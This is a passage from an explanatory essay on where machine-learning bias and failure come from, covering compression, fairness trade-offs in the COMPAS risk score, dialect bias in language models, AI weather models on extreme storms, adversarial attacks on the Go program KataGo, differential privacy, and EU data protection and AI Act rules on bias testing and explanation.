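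Her examples of design choices include how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Both can affect accuracy for groups with few examples. If a network learns common patterns before rare ones, stopping early will reduce accuracy most for these groups. Noise that hides one person's record can also obscure a pattern that only a few dozen people share.

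A large loss of accuracy for a small group barely changes the average score. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its error rate rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points. A developer could consider that drop acceptable for a model that runs twice as fast.

Compression, which makes a trained model smaller and cheaper to run, is the main test case. Pruning sets many of the model's parameters to zero, and quantization stores parameters with fewer digits. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), by Hooker and colleagues, looked for photographs of celebrities that compressed and uncompressed models labelled differently. It compared the label each type of model gave most often across many training runs, so that chance in a single run would not decide the result. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) cites such work as evidence that pruning can make models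 worse on unusual images, which often show people from marginalized groups.

Later findings are more mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) calls the effect of compression on bias an open question. According to its summary of image research, moderate pruning need not increase bias, but gaps for particular groups appear once developers remove a very large share of the parameters. Two studies of language models found pruning riskier than quantization.

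The evidence supports Hooker's basic point, since models trained on the same data can differ in which people their errors affect. Changing only the random seed can have this effect, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 100 language models, whose gender associations varied widely despite almost equal accuracy. But changing the design also has limits, because no choice of training length or compression method would have given the cost model data on which patients were ill.

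Part of the dispute is over who is responsible for bias. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) separates this question from where bias enters a system, and concludes that bias can enter through data collection, algorithm design or model building. The developers of the health software were responsible for a flaw in the data because they chose cost as the label.

### A conflict that clean data do not remove

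In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

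Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true and that one nearly forces the other. The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- $p$, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low-risk.
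- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people rated high-risk among those who do not reoffend.

Take a group of $n$ people. Of these, $pn$ reoffend, and the score correctly rates $pn(1-\text{FNR})$ of them as high-risk. These true positives are a share PPV of everyone rated high-risk, so for each true positive there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)n$ people who do not reoffend gives

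$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but $p$ differs, FPR must differ as well. For example, let PPV be 0.8 and FNR 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
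| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating, although the rating is equally reliable in both groups. If the groups' base rates differ, only a score with no false positives avoids this disparity.

In the Florida data on COMPAS, the recorded recidivism rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If the score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. This is true however the score is produced, and it applies equally to a judge who sorts people into two categories.

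Better records help only if they change the base rates. Courts want to know who reoffends, but the data show only whom the police caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If two groups reoffended at the same rate of 50%, but police caught 90% of reoffenders in one and 60% in the other, the recorded rates would be 45% and 30%. Correcting the records would make the rates equal and remove the conflict. If the true rates differ, perhaps because of poverty or past discrimination, perfect records would still show a difference, and the conflict would remain.

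One response is to decide which kind of equality matters for a particular use. Chouldechova describes three options, which the table illustrates with the two groups from the example. In each cell, the first figure is for the group with a base rate of 50%.

| What the designer gives up | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5% |
| Equal false negative rates | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% | 5% and 5% |
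| Equal predictive value | 89% and 67% | 20% and 20% | 10% and 10% |

The second option would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in the first group. Chouldechova thinks the third may be preferable in some cases, and notes that accepting even a small difference in predictive value allows a wide choice of error rates. A designer can achieve the third option by setting a different cut-off for each group, if the law permits.

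Critics of ProPublica had replied that error rates were the wrong test and that a score is fair if it indicates the same risk for everyone. A judge who has to interpret a score can reasonably demand this, but it offers little to a defendant who would not have reoffended and is treated more harshly because of the mistake. When a high score brings help instead of punishment, as in the health programme, a false positive does the person little harm and a false negative matters more. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

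The approach of Chen and colleagues suggests another reply, which is to make fewer errors. If better information raised PPV to 0.95 and lowered FNR to 0.05, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75. How far errors can be reduced depends on how predictable people are, and nobody has come close to those values in predicting reoffending.

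### Bias in language models

Language models learn from human-written text, so they can pick up prejudices that don't appear in any single label. Developers train them further to avoid offensive statements, but this reduces overt prejudice in their output more than it reduces bias in their judgments.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond to texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them, or sentence them to death, in hypothetical trials. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable answers. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted psychological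 tests of implicit attitudes and found that eight models trained to avoid prejudice still made stereotyped associations, for instance between men and science.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the results describe older models. A stereotyped association in a test also does not show how often a model will treat a hospital's patients unfairly.

A more direct way to test for bias is to change one detail in a real document. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment with 617 long-term care records, in which a researcher changed only the pronouns and other gendered words and had language models summarize both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men, but described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap, so learning from human text does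 not make this particular bias inevitable. Llama 3 could still have other biases.

Compressing a language model can change its biases. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but made the models' output less toxic, so a test for toxicity alone would have shown an improvement. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compared 11 methods of pruning and quantization. The changes in stereotyping differed between demographic groups, models and benchmarks, and models often remained fairly confident in answers that compression had made wrong. For speech recognition, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* cites a 2026 comparison of nine models in which the part that processes the audio mattered more for fairness than the size of the language model.

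Because the results are so uneven, a good average for one version of a model is weak evidence about another. A care provider that plans to use a compressed model would have to test that exact version on its own records, both as written and with the pronouns swapped.

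## What privacy and data protection rules change

If a hospital's model fails, the hospital may suspect that data protection rules are to blame because they kept useful records out of reach. A short argument tests that suspicion:

1. If data protection rules caused a difficulty, it would not occur where the rules do not apply.
2. It does occur there.
3. Therefore the rules are not its cause.

The first step of the argument is too strong. Even if a difficulty occurs where there are no data protection rules, the rules could still cause it elsewhere. The argument can establish only that the difficulty does not need the rules to occur, so abolishing them would not eliminate it. This conclusion applies to hospitals only if failures there arise in a similar way to failures in other fields. Cases from weather forecasting and the board game Go meet that condition fairly well.

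### A weather model that never saw a strong storm

Learned weather models now compete with the best physics-based forecasts. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that contains no information about identifiable people. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined whether one such model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the model on each, with different random starting parameters. They tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

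| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, sparing strong storms | About the same |
| The quarter with Category 3 to 5 storms removed | Much too weak |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

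The second row shows that the smaller amount of data does not explain the result in the third. Forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within a day in 2023, show the size of the difference. The researchers measured storms by the air pressure at the centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and counted those below 970 hectopascals as Category 5. Almost all the forecasts from the first two versions fell below 970. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980, which is slightly below the lowest tropical pressure in its training data, 988. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in that data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

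Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. The first three versions did about equally well on global weather and on weaker storms, and the version without strong storms also predicted the storms' paths about as well as the full one.

After strong tropical storms were removed, the training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. Those storms did not help the model, probably because different physical processes drive them and their wind and pressure are related differently. The model benefited more from strong tropical storms in another ocean. For 3 of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the model trained on the full data.

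The experiment covers one fairly old model and one type of weather, and more recent work is more favourable to learned models. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts over land in 2022 from a leading physics-based system and four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes. They scored how well each system predicted whether local records from 1979 to 2021 would be broken and by how much, counting both false alarms and missed records. The AI systems were better for heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin, but their advantage for wind shrank as the margin grew. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out a flaw in some earlier tests, which is that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome will fall short on days selected because they turned out extreme. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts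 for Extremes?* (2026), whether AI or physics-based models rank higher on extremes depends strongly on the measure.

That flaw cannot explain the result of Sun and colleagues, because every version of their model was tested on the same 20 storms. The two findings are also compatible. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be common in another, so a model can learn from similar weather elsewhere, as FourCastNet partly did across oceans. The version trained without strong storms had no comparable tropical storm from anywhere to learn from.

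Such gaps can matter even when nobody has deleted data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that another learned model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but not the rare paths with a sudden turn.

The storm experiment also supports part of the hospital's suspicion. The forecasts were good when the training data included strong storms and bad when it did not, and the reason the storms were missing made no difference. A privacy rule that kept developers from using the records of the sickest patients could likewise make a model's predictions worse for such patients.

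### Go programs with unlimited data

A shortage of data is hardly an issue in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learns by playing against itself, so its developers can generate as many games as their computers allow without using anyone's records.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They could show KataGo's network any position and observe its response, but they did not use its parameters. Their first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. After adding a rule against this, they trained another adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it.

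This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo did not search ahead. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program searching 10 million positions, it won 72%. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Human experts can also learn its strategy and use it to beat KataGo.

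KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against the defended programs.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples of the attack (version of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
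| Hand-made examples of the attack (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. The defences worked against the attacks they had been built for, but small changes to the ring, which a human player would handle easily, still defeated them. The adversary in the third row needed less than 5% of the defended program's computing power.

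The adversaries searched deliberately for positions KataGo handles badly, so these win rates don't indicate how often it would fail in ordinary games. But they show that a system with unlimited data and superhuman average performance can still fail on inputs that its data rarely contain. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent that plays the same way may seldom explore such positions. A hospital that trains a model on its own records has a similar problem when all of its patients come through the same referral system.

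KataGo's opacity also doesn't come from secrecy or privacy. Its networks and training history are public, but the researchers found its weakness by training an opponent, not by reading the parameters. The tiny network that computed XOR, which had 45,543 competing explanations, had not learned from personal data either.

### Winds that the records understate

Data bias also occurs in atmospheric records. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, probably in part because its values describe grid cells roughly 30 km across, which smooths out narrow peaks. This matters for predicting actual peak winds, but it is unrelated to privacy.

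The models appear to inherit the error. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied two AI systems trained on ERA5 and then adjusted with data from an operational forecasting system, in which cyclone winds are stronger. The better system, FGN, predicted the location more accurately than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But both AI systems still tended to underestimate peak winds, and their range of storm strengths remained close to ERA5's.

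This suggests, but does not prove, that the first stage of training had a lasting effect. The researchers had no version of the same model trained without that stage for comparison, and the systems may have understated the winds for other reasons. ERA5 is certainly biased, though, and its bias affects testing as well as training. A model tested against ERA5 will score worse for predicting the true wind, just as a model scored worse on the hospital's test for finding cases the radiologists had missed.

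All three difficulties therefore occur without personal data, through mechanisms that also operate in hospitals. Some privacy rules and techniques do make the difficulties worse where they apply, but that is a separate claim from the original suspicion.

### Privacy noise and small groups

Differential privacy is one such technique. It limits how much any one person's record can influence the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single person's record. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

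$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding one patient can make no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a very small allowance $\delta$. At each step of gradient descent, the usual method calculates a separate adjustment for each record, scales down any that exceeds a fixed limit, adds them up and then adds random noise. Suppose each record can push a parameter by at most 1 unit and the noise is typically 20 units. A pattern that 1,000 patients share can push the parameter by up to 1,000 units, so the noise hardly matters. If only ten patients share it, they can push the parameter by at most 10 units, which is half the typical noise.

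Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for groups with few examples. In a model that classified faces by gender, it widened the gap in accuracy between Black and White faces. They attributed this to both the noise added during training and the limit on how much each example can adjust the model. The limit affects rare and difficult examples most because they call for the largest adjustments.

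Later work shows that the extra loss need not be that large. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada and colleagues (2023) started with models already trained on other images and used differential privacy only when adapting them to the private data. Their accuracy came within a few percentage points of the best models without privacy protection, and their medical classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary ones did. Some loss is still unavoidable, because a procedure that returns nearly the same model with or without a particular patient's record cannot learn a pattern found only in that record.

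The GDPR does not specifically require differential privacy. Developers who adopt it have chosen it from several ways of protecting records, so the law is at most an indirect cause of the resulting loss of accuracy.

### Who agrees to share records

Consent can skew a dataset if some groups consent more often than others. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from group A, of whom 80% consent, and 100 from group B, of whom 40% consent. The dataset then contains 720 people from A and 40 from B, so B's share falls from 10% to about 5%. If the hospital knows who belongs to each group, it can give B's records more weight, although its estimates for B will still rest on only 40 people.

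Weighting by group does not help if consent also depends on illness. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients in group B have pneumonia, and 4 of them consent, along with 36 of the 80 patients without pneumonia. The sample again has 40 people, but 10% of them have pneumonia instead of 20%. The hospital could correct the rate if it knew the true one, but it could not correct for consent that also depended on something it never recorded, such as how severe the symptoms were. Asking more patients in the same way would produce a larger sample with the same skew.

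Requiring consent to use medical records can bias the data, but the effect varies. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies and found that people who consented differed from those who refused, but the differences had no consistent direction or size. A developer therefore cannot apply a standard correction. This source of bias disappears where a hospital may use records on a legal ground other than consent.

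### Testing for bias without knowing who is who

Data protection rules conflict most directly with bias testing when they restrict the use of sensitive attributes. Checking whether a model makes more errors for one ethnic group requires knowing which patients belong to it. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias in health-cost scores only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. But the GDPR treats ethnic origin, health and several other attributes as special categories of data and prohibits their use unless an exception applies.

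The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, originally made an exception for bias testing only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Other conditions include:

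- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The organization protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms and strict access controls.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that the exception remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to National Law Review.

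The new article weakens the objection that European law prevents bias testing, but some obstacles remain. It permits the use of data on ethnicity, but a hospital that never asked patients their ethnicity will still lack the data. The ban on access by other parties could make it difficult for outside researchers to repeat a study like that of Obermeyer and colleagues, at least under this exception. The duty to delete the data is also a problem under distribution shift, because a hospital that has corrected a bias this year may need the same data next year to check that the bias has not returned. The article also does not require the newly covered organizations to test for bias.

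### What free use of every record would repair

The table shows what would happen to the flaws in a hospital's model if a law allowed developers to use every existing record for any purpose.

| Flaw | Would free use repair it? |
|---|---|
| Patients who refused consent are missing | Yes, if the hospital holds their records |
| Nobody has compared error rates between ethnic groups | Yes, if someone recorded ethnicity and runs the test |
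| Privacy noise has reduced accuracy for a small group | Yes, developers could train without the noise |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Sometimes, if records from other hospitals contradict it |
| Radiologists missed cases of pneumonia | In part, since later records may reveal some of them |
| Some people never saw a doctor | No |
| The label is cost instead of illness | No, because someone still has to choose a better label |
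| A new scanner or disease appears after training | No, because there are no records of it yet |
| Nobody can follow how the model reaches its output | No |

More records could considerably benefit a patient in a small group. They can also do harm, as when Zech and colleagues combined data from two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia and the models used the hospital as a cue. The health-care software that predicted cost needed a better label rather than more records.

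Weather forecasting suggests what to expect from a law that gives researchers freer access to data, because its researchers already have free use of decades of global records. Their models are excellent on the whole, but FourCastNet made the strongest storms somewhat too weak even with every storm in its training data. Relaxing access rules also could not make the winds in ERA5, the dataset it was trained on, more accurate.

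### Rights to an explanation

Data protection law also gives people rights to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

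The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too risky. The firm behind the assessment told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

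The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The Court suggested that the firm could tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

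This standard fits the technical evidence rather well. It requires the firm to describe what it actually did, so the explanation must be faithful to the model rather than a plausible story that doesn't match it. Even the owner of an opaque model can provide the suggested form of explanation by running the model again with changed data. A list of SHAP scores would be a poor substitute, since the scores may not show whether raising an applicant's income would help her.

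The ruling does less about opacity itself. Even if nobody understands how a bank's network works, the bank can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month. Many other changes might also have reversed the decision, and the bank can choose which to mention. The ruling does give companies a reason to prefer models that people can read, because those models cost less to explain.

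Article 22 of the GDPR would not normally apply if a doctor makes the diagnosis and only consults the pneumonia model, because the decision is not fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers some decisions in which people take part. It lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the organization that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right is limited to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. A diagnostic model usually counts as high-risk under the rules for medical devices instead, so the patient might have no such right.

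Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation that developers must prepare for high-risk systems, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, and test results on accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. Most of these items concern what developers did, which they can describe even if nobody understands the trained model. Statements about the model's internal mechanism would be less dependable, because defensible settings often led to contradictory accounts of a single model in Mahale's study.

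These documentation duties are not yet in force. The European Union has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The postponement also covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

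### Whether privacy and explanation conflict

Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, argue that the law cannot deliver both privacy and explanations. Their argument has four steps:

1. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can properly explain an output without examining the training data.
2. A person who trusts the company may accept a general explanation, but a person who sues it will demand proof that the explanation is true.
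3. That proof requires the full training data. A claimant who suspects discrimination is unlikely to accept an anonymized version.
4. The training data concern other people, so disclosing them violates those people's privacy.

The second step is convincing, and the Austrian case illustrates it, since the firm's explanation of the woman's score appeared to be false. An expert in that case proposed that the firm also give her a list of other people's scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

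The first step is too broad. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have got her the loan, an expert can check the bank's answer using only the model and her own data. The training data matter when she wants to know why the model came to treat applicants as it does. An applicant who claims that it learned to discriminate from the bank's past decisions would have good reason to ask for those data, and the conflict does arise in her case.

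The Court of Justice has since set out a procedure for such conflicts. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the claimant may see. The Court also held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

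Grant and Wischik doubted that private review by a judge would work. Their doubt is still partly justified, because the claimant has to rely on somebody else's reading of the evidence, and a judge would need expert help to find a bias in millions of records. But an expert can test other people's records without showing them to the claimant, so she does not have to choose between having no explanation and exposing everyone in the training data.
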